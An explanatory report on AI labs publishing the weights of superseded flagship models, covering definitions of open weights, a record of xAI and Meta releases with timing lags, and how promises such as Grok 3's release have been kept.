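# Open-weight releases of earlier frontier models: the record, the incentives and how to forecast a single release

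## What counts as releasing an earlier model's weights

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them on their own machines and charge customers to use them through a website or over the internet. Some companies also publish models as files that anyone can copy and run. A few do something in between, keeping their best model private while it is the product and publishing it after a better one has replaced it. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, did this with Grok 2, and Meta did something close to it with Muse Spark. Most AI companies have never done it. Researchers who built experiments on an old model would like to know whether it will be published, and so would people who worry that a freely copied model could be misused. Any estimate depends first on what would count as publication.

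### Weights, and what a copy allows

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation. Training adjusts these numbers over a large body of text until the model predicts well. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture, meaning the layout of the computation. Someone with the weights, the architecture and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

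*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for scientists, having a model differs from having an account with the company that runs it. A downloaded model stays fixed, whereas a hosted one can change under the same name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment. A hosted model also runs with hidden instructions, filters and other software, and an outsider cannot tell which part of the behaviour comes from the model itself. With the weights, a researcher can run the model without these additions, see its full set of output probabilities and study its internal workings, which no hosted chat service permits.

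Other users care more about control. With the weights, they can retrain the model for their own purposes, keep private documents on their own machines, and keep using it if the supplier stops offering it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the coding tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor's users in November. The two companies later struck a deal that kept the models available, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*, but the users had no say in it.

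A copy of the weights is of little use without the hardware to run it. On its download page for *Grok 2*, xAI says the model is about 500 gigabytes and needs eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Large models often use only a fraction of their weights on each piece of text, which saves computation but not storage. Meta's published version of Muse Spark uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, but Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) notes that the user must still store all of them.

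Publishing a model's weights is permanent because everyone who downloads them has a copy. The lab can delete its own page, but it cannot delete the files on other people's disks, and those people can alter them and upload them again. xAI's page for Grok 2 lists seven retrained versions, ten compressed ones and a merger with another model, all made by outsiders. A licence gives the lab a legal claim against a misuser it can identify, but it doesn't let the lab recover the file. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on policy for open models, describes this as having "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards relatively easily. A lab that hosts its model can instead patch a flaw, ban an abuser or shut the model down. Michaelov and colleagues note that a particular download can still vanish,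 so they advise researchers to keep their own copy. An obscure model might become unavailable in practice, but a lab that publishes a famous one cannot count on that.

### Open weights and open source

Weights are open when anyone may download them, whatever the licence lets people do afterwards. Open source is a stricter standard, although companies and headline writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

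Under version 1.0 of the OSI's definition of open source AI, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms meaningful, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but must describe that data and say where it came from. The same conditions apply to anything labelled "open source weights".

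Hardly any well-known release meets them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none shipped the data recipe. Mozilla prints the ten criteria of the OSI's older software definition beneath that finding, but those criteria don't mention training data, so the OSI's AI definition is the relevant comparison. The standard can be met, however. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together. A presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, lists Pythia, OLMo and Amber as examples of open-source AI, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the models that fall short.

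The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry an OSI-approved licence, but warns that this does not make them open-source AI. Grok-1, xAI's first published model, is an example. xAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, but Willison's *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024) noted how little the company disclosed about the training data.

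Not everyone accepts the OSI's standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records continuing disagreement over which components a developer must publish and whether restrictions on use are compatible with open source. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found that members know and argue about the missing data and code but still judge a release mainly by what they can do with the weights.

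For forecasting, the practical users' test of whether the weights can be downloaded works better. If a question used the OSI definition of "open source", the answer would have been no for all sixteen of Mozilla's releases, leaving almost nothing to predict. A lab also loses control of its model once the weights can be downloaded, whether or not it publishes the data recipe.

### Old flagships and their lookalikes

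A lab's flagship is the most capable model it offers to the public at a given time. This excludes models kept for internal use and the smaller, cheaper ones sold alongside the flagship. It becomes a superseded flagship once the lab ships a more capable model. Grok 2 clearly fits this definition. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* (2025) quotes Musk calling it "our best model last year" when he announced the release of its weights.

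Muse Spark is harder to classify. Meta published weights derived from version 1.2 after its developer site had begun to list *Muse Spark 1.3*, so the model had a successor in its own line. But Arab 48 reports that Meta also has a stronger family, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Whether Muse Spark 1.2 was ever Meta's flagship, or only the best of its second tier, depends on when Muse Wonder reached the public. Labs with several product lines will keep producing cases like this, and a forecaster who collects past releases has to judge each one separately.

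Several other events make similar headlines without putting an old flagship in anyone's hands.

A purpose-built open model is a new model that a lab makes to publish. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the standard example. It comes in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2. The release did not include the weights of GPT-4o, a former mainstay of ChatGPT. If anything, a lab that offers a purpose-built open model has less need to release the weights of an old product, so it would be a mistake to read gpt-oss as a first step towards releasing GPT-4o.

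A lab can also publish a small model distilled from a flagship. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", gaining some of its skill without containing any of its weights. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its Muse models and published it under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, less than a twenty-seventh of the number in the Muse Spark weights that Meta published later. Its design is also different, because it uses all its parameters on every piece of text (Raschka, *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*). Raschka thought the teacher was probably Muse Spark, which was then available only through Meta's paid interface.

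A company can also publish code without weights. In July 2026 xAI published the code for Grok Build, a program that lets a model write and edit software on the user's computer, within about a day of an outcry over the tool uploading users' whole directories, including private keys, to the company's servers. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code under Apache 2.0. The release doesn't include a model, so users who want to run everything themselves must supply their own. SpaceX, now xAI's owner, has since rebranded Cursor as Grok Build too, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) describes. Someone who searches for "Grok" and "open source" will therefore find many results unrelated to whether Grok 3's weights are public.

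A leak differs from the other cases because it can put the flagship's real weights into circulation, but without the lab's consent, as when someone steals the file or an employee uploads it by mistake. Leaked weights run as well as published ones and are as hard to recall, so the distinction hardly matters for most questions about misuse. It does matter for forecasting, because a leak depends on the lab's security and on who is trying to break it, and a history of voluntary releases provides very little evidence about either.

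### One name, several files

Even when a lab publishes an old flagship, people can disagree about whether it is the model they had been using. Training happens in stages. Pre-training, the long and expensive stage, produces a base model that continues text but has not learned to hold a conversation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A lab can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training, and one product name may refer to any of these checkpoints.

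| Release | Stage of training | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | Base checkpoint from the end of pre-training | 314 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 | Chat model after post-training | About 500 gigabytes, in 42 files | xAI's own community licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Post-trained model with extra safety training | 816 billion parameters | Meta's own licence, with limited commercial terms |

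xAI released Grok-1 as a base model. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) states that the checkpoint was not tuned for dialogue or any other purpose. People who had chatted with Grok could therefore download only the model it was built from, not the tuned version they had used.

For Grok 2, by contrast, the company published the chat model but, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026), neither the base weights nor any training code or data. The licence is also much tighter. Users may not train other large models with Grok 2, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* explains. The Decoder describes commercial use as allowed within xAI's guidelines, while Beebom describes the licence as non-commercial and research-only. Musk announced the release as Grok 2.5, but the files and their hosting page are labelled Grok 2, and xAI describes the contents only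 as a model it trained and used in 2024.

Meta changed the model before releasing its weights. In August 2026 it promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Arab 48, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, describes as version 1.2 with further safety training to suit it for use outside Meta's own controls. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) confirms the additional training and gives the open setting as the reason. A developer who wants a strong model to build on may never notice the difference, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment run on the hosted version 1.2, because further training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody has measured for that experiment.

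### The question to forecast

A usable forecast predicts whether a specific model's weights will be downloadable by a specific date, and identifies who decides whether they are.

The release date is easy to determine if the question is about when the files became downloadable, not when the lab announced them. "Downloadable" should mean that anyone can get the files, even if the licence is restrictive. Sending weights to a few approved researchers does not count.

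Most of the difficulty comes from M. A sensible default is to count any weights that the lab itself publishes and that come from the old model's line of training, whether the lab stopped early, as with Grok-1, or trained further, as with Muse Spark Open. Under that rule, Grok 2 counts under either of its names, but gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer and Grok Build don't. A stricter judge could reasonably hold that Muse Spark 1.2 remains unpublished, because the model Meta's customers used is not the one on the download page.

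The question should therefore specify who decides what counts as a release. In a private forecast, the forecaster decides and can fix the rule in advance. In a public forecasting contest or a prediction market, where people bet on the answer, the decision belongs to whoever applies the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question as yes or no. If those rules do not say whether a base checkpoint or a retrained version counts, part of the uncertainty is about how the judge will rule, and studying the lab will not remove that part.

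## The record of past releases

xAI and Meta are the only large AI companies that have clearly published a flagship's weights after replacing it with a better model. xAI did so with Grok 2 in August 2025, and Meta with Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026. xAI had also published Grok-1 in March 2024, but at that point the public had no newer Grok to use.

Two intervals describe the timing of a release. The launch lag runs from the day the public could first use the model to the day its weights were released. The succession lag runs from the launch of the model's successor to the release of the weights, and it is negative if the weights came out first. For models that are still closed, the table gives the time elapsed by 5 December 2026, so the true lag can only be longer.

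| Model | Public launch | Successor's launch | Weights published | Launch lag | Succession lag | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Late March 2024 (Grok-1.5) | 17 March 2024 | About 4 months | About −12 days | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok-1.5 | Spring 2024 | 13 August 2024 (Grok 2) | None known | Over 2½ years | Over 27 months | – |
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | 17 February 2025 (Grok 3) | About 23 August 2025 | About 12 months | About 6 months | xAI Community License |
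| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | July 2025 (Grok 4) | None known | Over 21 months | Over 16 months | – |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 9 July 2026 (1.1) | None known | Over 7 months | Over 4 months | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 5 August 2026 (1.2) | None known | Over 4 months | 4 months | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 2 September 2026 (1.3) | 15 October 2026, after further training | 71 days | 43 days | Muse Model License |
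| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | 12 October 2026 (Muse Wonder) | None known | 3 months | Over 7 weeks | – |

The table's xAI entries stop at Grok 3 because the fourth generation was still current in August 2026, when the company launched Grok 4.6 as its flagship, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would add many more rows without a release date for their weights, and these companies are discussed later.

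### Grok-1 and Grok-1.5

xAI dates the launch of Grok-1 to November 2023 in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). On 17 March 2024 it published the weights as a torrent, a file that downloaders pass between their own computers. Willison put the size at 318 gigabytes and reckoned that running the model would take about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far beyond any home machine of the time.

In *Grok-1.5*, the announcement of Grok-1's successor, xAI says it had released the Grok-1 weights two weeks earlier. Çıtak (2024) had covered the new model by 29 March in *xAI’s Grok-1.5 upgrade brings more context and sharper mind*. xAI offered Grok-1.5 only to early testers and existing users, starting "in the coming days". Grok-1 was therefore still the best model xAI offered on the day its weights came out.

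Grok-1 was arguably already an old model when xAI released it. The published checkpoint dated from October 2023, when pre-training ended, and xAI described the release as a glimpse of the progress it had made up to November. By late March, xAI was reporting that Grok-1.5 scored 50.6% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 23.9% for Grok-1. On the programming test HumanEval, the scores were 74.1% and 63.2%. xAI had presumably made most of that improvement by the time it published the older weights.

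Labs nearly always have something better in development, so if an unreleased successor made a model old, almost any open release would count as an old model, including Llama and DeepSeek on their launch days. The successor's public release date is also the only date an outsider can check. Grok-1 is therefore best treated as a closed flagship that xAI opened early, and it is poor evidence about what the company does with a model once a better one is on sale.

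Grok-1.5 is better evidence on that point, though people mention it much less. It was xAI's leading model for about four months, until xAI replaced it with Grok-2 on 13 August 2024 (xAI, *Grok-2 Beta Release*, 2024). According to an educational guide to AI models by VIPS, xAI never released Grok-1.5's weights.

xAI went 17 months between its first release of weights and its second. Futurism, writing in the week Grok 3 launched, pointed out that Grok 1 was still the only model xAI had opened, while Musk was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning openness. Anyone who had looked for a pattern in February 2025 would have found one release of a current model, followed by nothing.

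### Grok 2

xAI launched Grok 2 to paying users of X, Musk's social network, on 13 August 2024, with access for developers to follow later that month. Its successor has two plausible launch dates. xAI's own post about Grok 3 carries the date 19 February 2025, but the company had already unveiled the model in a livestream late on Monday 17 February, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) describes. The table uses the livestream.

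The weights' release date is also slightly uncertain. It is usually given as 23 August 2025, but xAI gives no date on the download page. Geek News Central's *Elon Musk Says xAI Has Open Sourced Grok 2.5* (2025) followed on 24 August. An error of one day would not matter here, because the weights came out about a year after the model launched and about six months after its successor did.

The choice of version matters more. Musk called the published model Grok 2.5. *Grok 3*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares Grok 3 with an xAI model dated 12 December 2024, apparently a later version of Grok 2. If the files contain that version, the launch lag shrinks from twelve months to about eight. Epoch AI also dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, seven weeks after the livestream. It may be counting from the day developers got access, which xAI said in February was some weeks away. Using that date shortens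 the succession lag to four and a half months. None of these choices is wrong, but a forecaster who dates one model from a livestream and another from a developer launch can create a difference of weeks that is unrelated to either lab's behaviour.

Grok 2's licence is much stricter than Grok-1's. The version that xAI (2025) updated on 4 November 2025 is revocable. Reports have disagreed about whether the model is non-commercial, but the updated text permits commercial use by companies that follow xAI's acceptable use policy. The licence ends automatically if the user breaches it or joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, and a user in breach must delete every copy.

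The Grok 2 licence is not entirely consistent. One clause forbids using the model's outputs to train other general-purpose models, and a later clause states that the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs. A company thinking of building on Grok 2 would want a lawyer to review the two clauses. Because the same lab released two models under very different terms, it is harder to forecast whether a release will have a permissive licence than whether the weights will be available to download.

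### The pattern people see in xAI's releases

Only Grok 2 clearly fits the pattern that news reports often attribute to xAI, of opening each model once its successor is established. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes this pattern and cites Grok 1 as an example, but no newer version was available when xAI opened Grok 1. Grok-1.5 is also an exception, unless the pattern covers only whole-numbered generations.

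Even Grok 2 only loosely fits the pattern of a developer opening its previous generation. xAI published Grok 2's weights about six weeks after it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, so the model was two generations old. Grok 3, the previous generation, stayed closed.

A single case can support two different rules, which give different due dates for Grok 3. If xAI opens a model about six months after its successor launches, Grok 3 was due around January 2026, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and it is now nearly a year late. If xAI instead opens a model once two newer generations exist, Grok 3 is not due until a fifth generation ships, so its absence today is expected. Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which suggests he did not have the second rule in mind, though xAI may still be following it in practice.

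Grok 3's weights appear to be still unpublished, although the direct evidence is thin. In February 2026, TechBriefly described the release as still to come. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that a year had passed since the promise with no release, which would date the summary to around August 2026. It is a weak source, and it refers to the model's "source code" where it presumably means the weights. Epoch AI labels Grok 3 as closed, but it gives the same label to the xAI model of December 2024. If that is the model xAI published as Grok 2, the label probably records how a model launched and would not change when the lab later published the weights.

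The lack of any announcement is more persuasive. Grok 2's release made the news within about a day, and Grok 3's would be hard to miss because the model is better known and its release was publicly promised. For someone with money or a reputation at stake, xAI's account on Hugging Face, where it posted Grok 2, is still worth checking, which takes a minute.

### Muse Spark

Meta moved much faster. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team* described this as a departure from the company's earlier Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. Version 1.1 followed on 9 July and version 1.2 on 5 August, according to Tenten, a site for developers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that version 1.3 began to roll out on 2 September.

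Meta then launched the stronger Muse Wonder family on Monday 12 October, according to The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable to date. Nobody outside Meta could buy access to Muse Wonder before October, so Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's flagship, the best model it sold, for the four weeks between 5 August and 2 September.

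Meta published the weights on 15 October, 71 days after version 1.2 launched, 43 days after version 1.3 replaced it (the succession lag as defined here), and three days after Muse Wonder launched. The three-day gap is more suggestive, since it looks as though Meta waited until it had a new tier to sell before giving away part of the old one. But Meta had said in August that it would publish these weights, and with so many launches that autumn, two could easily have fallen in the same week by chance.

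xAI had already launched Grok 3 and Grok 4 when it released the weights of Grok 2, and Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder when it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Each company kept its two newer models closed. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern fits the record at least as well as the idea that labs open the model they have just replaced.

A strict reader would exclude Muse Spark 1.2 from the record because of the extra safety training, which would leave only one clean release in the industry.

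Meta's pace also makes its lags hard to compare with xAI's. xAI took about six months to replace Grok 2, while Meta replaced each of its three most recent Muse Spark versions within six weeks. When a lab ships that often, a flagship can be superseded while it is still nearly new, so a forecaster can infer little from a short succession lag about how willing the lab is to release its technology. The launch lag is a safer measure for such a lab because it does not depend on how the company numbers its updates.

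The number of failures also depends on whether we count versions or generations. Meta has opened one superseded version of Muse Spark and left three closed, but if we count by generation, it has opened Muse Spark. Nobody seems to be asking for version 1.1, and a researcher who wanted a capable Meta model to study would be content with version 1.2, though a historian of a particular experiment would not. The same choice determines whether Grok-1.5 is a missed release or a minor update that xAI had no reason to release.

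### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

These three companies have built many of the best-known flagship models of the past six years, and none of them is known to have released the weights of one after replacing it.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, announcing the model in February 2019 and releasing the largest version nine months later, in November. It has since launched and replaced GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) without publishing the weights of any of them. OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2 was gpt-oss in August 2025, which rules out any quiet release of an older model before then. GPT-3's weights have now gone unreleased for more than six years since its launch, and GPT-4's for more than three and a half.

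Google similarly publishes a family of purpose-built open models, Gemma, but is not known to have released weights for PaLM, its main large model before 2023, or for any retired version of Gemini. Unlike both companies, Anthropic has no line of open models. Every Claude model the public has used has run on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners control.

A "none" is harder to establish than a release date. Labs announce when they publish a model's weights but not when they keep them closed, so the evidence for most of these negatives is that nobody has reported a release. For GPT-4 or an early Claude, that is good evidence, because thousands of people would have downloaded the weights on the first day and discussed them widely. It is weaker for a half-forgotten model like Grok-1.5, whose release might have drawn only a few forum posts.

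Any base rate depends heavily on whether it counts the labs that have never released the weights of an old flagship. The table includes xAI and Meta because each has released at least one. A forecaster who used the table alone to judge whether OpenAI will release GPT-4o would be applying the record of those two companies to one that has never made such a release.

### Mistral, Baidu and Alibaba

Some labs are harder to classify because they publish one model's weights but not the next one's, or sell access to a model for a few weeks before publishing its weights.

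Mistral, a French company, launched its first Large model in February 2024 without public weights. It dates the next, Large 2, to 24 July 2024 and lists it with open weights under a research licence. Willison noted at the time, in *Mistral Large 2*, that the weights came out with the model, though commercial users had to use Mistral's paid service. Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and presented it as an open model from the start. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists it with 675 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence.

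Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The weights were out by 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral had used the three weeks to train the model further, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, so here too the released model differed slightly from the one people had tried in the preview.

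Mistral launched Large 4 in two steps, first as a closed model and then with open weights. It had announced the date for publishing the weights before any customer had used the model, and it still called Large 4 its flagship when it published them. The launch therefore differs from the cases in the table. It is good evidence about whether Mistral keeps to its schedule, but very little evidence about whether a company will go back and open a model it has stopped selling.

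Like Mistral, the Chinese search company Baidu planned to publish its model's weights before it launched the product. It announced in February 2025 that it would open ERNIE 4.5 at the end of June, launched it as a hosted product in March, and published the weights under Apache 2.0 on 30 June, a launch lag of about three and a half months. ERNIE 4.5 could be counted as superseded by then, because Baidu had released a faster Turbo version in April, but the next full generation, ERNIE 5.0, did not arrive until November.

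Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, including one from April 2025 that Epoch AI lists as open, but it has kept its largest models, which carry the Max name, on its own servers. Qwen2.5-Max came out in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max replaced it that September, with no known release of the older model's weights. Even a leading publisher of open-weight models may therefore never release the weights of a flagship it has replaced.

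When a lab becomes more open, it often starts with its next model, so the change does not mean it will also release older ones. Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025 without public weights. It later published the weights of Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model whose scale AI Productivity's *Mistral Releases 128-Billion Parameter Open-Weight Model on Hugging Face* compares to that of other providers' flagships. Mistral is not known to have released the weights of Medium 3 or of its first Large model. OpenAI made a comparable choice when it built gpt-oss as a new open-weight model and did not release GPT-4's weights.

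### Why models that were open from the start don't count

The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot usually publish a model's weights at launch or very soon after, as Meta did throughout the Llama years. These are some of the most important open releases, but they don't belong in a record of earlier models' releases, even though that record has far too few cases.

The forecast is about whether a lab will open a model that is closed today. DeepSeek's models were never closed, so they can't show how long closed models take to be opened, and including them would fill much of the sample with irrelevant cases.

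Three of the eight models in the table, or about 38%, have published weights. Adding ten models that were open from their first day would raise the figure to thirteen out of eighteen, or 72%, even though no lab with a closed model would have behaved any differently. It would also reduce the typical wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights to zero, and a forecaster might conclude that a lab that had not published after a month never would.

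Models have to be sorted individually because companies change how they release them. Meta's Muse Spark belongs in the table, although its Llama models do not. If DeepSeek sold its next flagship as a closed product, that model would belong in the table from launch, whatever the company had done before.

Models that were open from the start are still modest evidence about a later release. They show that a lab has the staff, the legal templates and the habit of putting large files online, which makes the release easier. Mistral and Meta had all of these before they published Large 4 and Muse Spark. Anthropic has never published a Claude model's weights, so it would have to work out more of this for the first time.

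### How far the table can be trusted

The table is reasonably good evidence that a lab may release the weights of a superseded flagship, and that few do. It also gives a rough idea of timing. One lab released the weights 43 days after the successor's launch and 71 days after the model's own, and the other took about six months and a year. With only two cases, the middle of either range is a weak guide to when another lab would release.

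The record is much weaker evidence about what xAI or Meta will do next, because the eight rows reflect far fewer than eight independent decisions. Musk personally announced the release of Grok 2 and answered "Yes" on X when someone asked about Grok 3. Whatever leads him to delay one model could easily delay the next, so Grok 3's long wait should lower expectations for Grok 4 as well. Meta closed its main line of models in April 2026, saying only that it might open future versions, then published one in October. Since it changed course within six months under the same leadership, it could do so again.

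Most lists of past releases start from the ones the compiler remembers, which also biases them because they miss models that stayed closed. The release of Grok 2's weights made headlines in August 2025, but no outlet reported in August 2024 that xAI had replaced Grok-1.5 and left it closed. A list built from headlines would include Grok-1, Grok 2 and Muse Spark, and would make it look as if labs always open their old models.

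The remedy is to list every flagship a lab has sold, in order, before looking up which ones it opened. That is how Grok-1.5 and the three closed versions of Muse Spark got into the table. Public databases are of limited help with this. Besides the doubt about Epoch AI's closed label, the European Open Source AI Index gives Grok 2's release date as August 2025, when the weights were released, although people had been using the model for a year. Subtracting one database's dates from another's could easily give a launch lag of zero for Grok 2, the best case on record.

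## Promises to publish weights and how they were kept

Labs usually announce in advance that they will publish a model's weights. xAI and Meta publicly promised to publish the weights of four of the eight flagships in the release record: Grok-1, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Muse Spark 1.2. They have since done so for all but Grok 3. Neither company made a specific promise about Grok-1.5 or the other three versions of Muse Spark, and all four remain closed.

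No lab is known to have released the weights of an old flagship model without announcing it first, so a forecaster should begin by looking for a promise that names the model. Even with a promise, the release may come late. Of the four promised models, xAI released Grok-1 within the time Musk had given, Grok 2 and Muse Spark 1.2 came late, and Grok 3 is more than nine months overdue.

Slippage, the time between the promised date and the release, is hard to calculate because most promises contain no exact date. The table therefore gives a range, counting "weeks" as four to eight weeks, "months" as three to five months, and "about 6 months" as six to eight months. These cut-offs are arbitrary but the same for every company. Waits for unpublished models are counted up to 5 December 2026.

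| Model | Date of promise | Timing given | Weights published | Wait | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024 | "This week" | 17 March 2024 | 6 days | None |
| AlphaFold 3 | Mid-May 2024 | Within six months | 11 November 2024, to academics on request | Just under 6 months | None |
| Grok 2 | 17 February 2025 | Once Grok 3 is stable, in a few months | About 23 August 2025 | 187 days | 37 to 98 days |
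| OpenAI's open-weight model (gpt-oss) | 31 March 2025 | "In the coming months" | 5 August 2025 | 127 days | None to 36 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5 April 2025 (preview only) | None | No | 20 months | No date to measure from |
| Grok 3 | About 23 August 2025 | "In about 6 months" | No | Over 15 months | At least 226 to 285 days |
| Grok 3, again | 8 February 2026 | None ("Yes") | No | 300 days | No date to measure from |
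| Future versions of Muse Spark | April 2026 | None (a hope) | 15 October 2026 (version 1.2) | About 6 months | No date to measure from |
| xAI's v8-small | Late May 2026 | By the end of 2026 | None known | Over 6 months | Not yet due |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 10 August 2026 | "In the coming weeks" | 15 October 2026 | 66 days | 10 to 38 days |

### Musk's promises about Grok

On Monday 11 March 2024 Musk posted on X that xAI would open source Grok "this week". The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok* reported that the weights and architecture were free to download by Sunday. The promise was easy to keep because xAI had finished training the checkpoint five months earlier. Musk had also sued OpenAI less than two weeks before the post for abandoning its founding principles. Someone who promises a release six days ahead has probably already decided on it and had people prepare the files.

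xAI made its next promise during the Grok 3 livestream on 17 February 2025, and news outlets reported it differently. According to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*, xAI would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was running stably, which it expected within a few months. Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals* describes a general policy of opening previous versions as soon as the latest one was fully mature. Both accounts cover Grok 2, but the general policy would also cover Grok-1.5, and Grok 3 once Grok 4 had matured.

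xAI published Grok 2 about six months after the livestream. Whether that was late depends on when Grok 3 became stable, and xAI had given no test for that. The company could have said in May that Grok 3 still needed work, and no outsider could have shown otherwise. It launched Grok 4 before it published Grok 2's weights, so it had presumably finished most of its work on Grok 3 by then. A promise that depends on the successor's maturity therefore shows what the lab intends, but leaves the lab to choose the date.

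Musk's promise about Grok 3 had no such condition. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* quotes his August 2025 post: "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months." Six months after the post was around 23 February 2026.

News reports altered this promise, too. The Daily Star summarized it as "within the next six months", which turns an approximate date into a deadline. Alomar, in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, called Grok 3 the newest version of xAI's chatbot, although the article also says that Grok 4 had come out the month before. Someone who read only the headline could think Musk had announced a new product. A forecast that depends on a few weeks needs the exact wording of the original post.

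On Sunday 8 February 2026, about two weeks before the six months were up, someone on X asked Musk about making Grok 3 openly available, and he replied "Yes". TechBriefly (2026) described this as fulfilling the August pledge, but xAI had published nothing. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that the release would come "soon", although Musk's reply gave no timing.

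SpaceX had acquired xAI less than a week earlier, and a new owner might well have dropped such a promise. Musk's reply suggests that he still meant to publish Grok 3. But he gave no new date and didn't mention the old one, which was by then close enough that a company about to release the model could have given an exact day.

February passed without a release. In the summer of 2026, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) noted that the window had closed months earlier and that there was no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face. No release is known since then. By 5 December the promised release was 285 days overdue counting from the six-month mark, or 226 days if "about 6 months" is stretched to eight.

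xAI has been running Grok 3 for customers since February 2025, so unfinished training can't explain the delay. The company may be worried about competitors, held up by legal or safety checks, or busy with newer models, but it has not said which. The reason matters for a forecast because a legal check eventually ends, whereas xAI may be just as busy next year.

Musk's record on software promises is better, though It's FOSS calls the overall record mixed. A 2023 release of X's recommendation code never got its update. xAI published the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed in January 2026 and issued a promised update in May. In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review, with outside reviewers to confirm that it matches what X runs. He does sometimes deliver, but mostly on code, and xAI can publish a feed's ranking code without giving away a trained model that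 others could offer in competition with its own.

Another promise about weights is due this month. In late May 2026, Musk announced that xAI had trained V9-Medium, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. RBC-Ukraine's *Маск готує реліз Grok V9-Medium* (2026) reported that xAI also planned to open the previous version, the 0.5-trillion-parameter v8-small, by the end of the year. The article refers to opening the model's code, but xAI published the weights of both models it has opened so far, Grok-1 and Grok 2.

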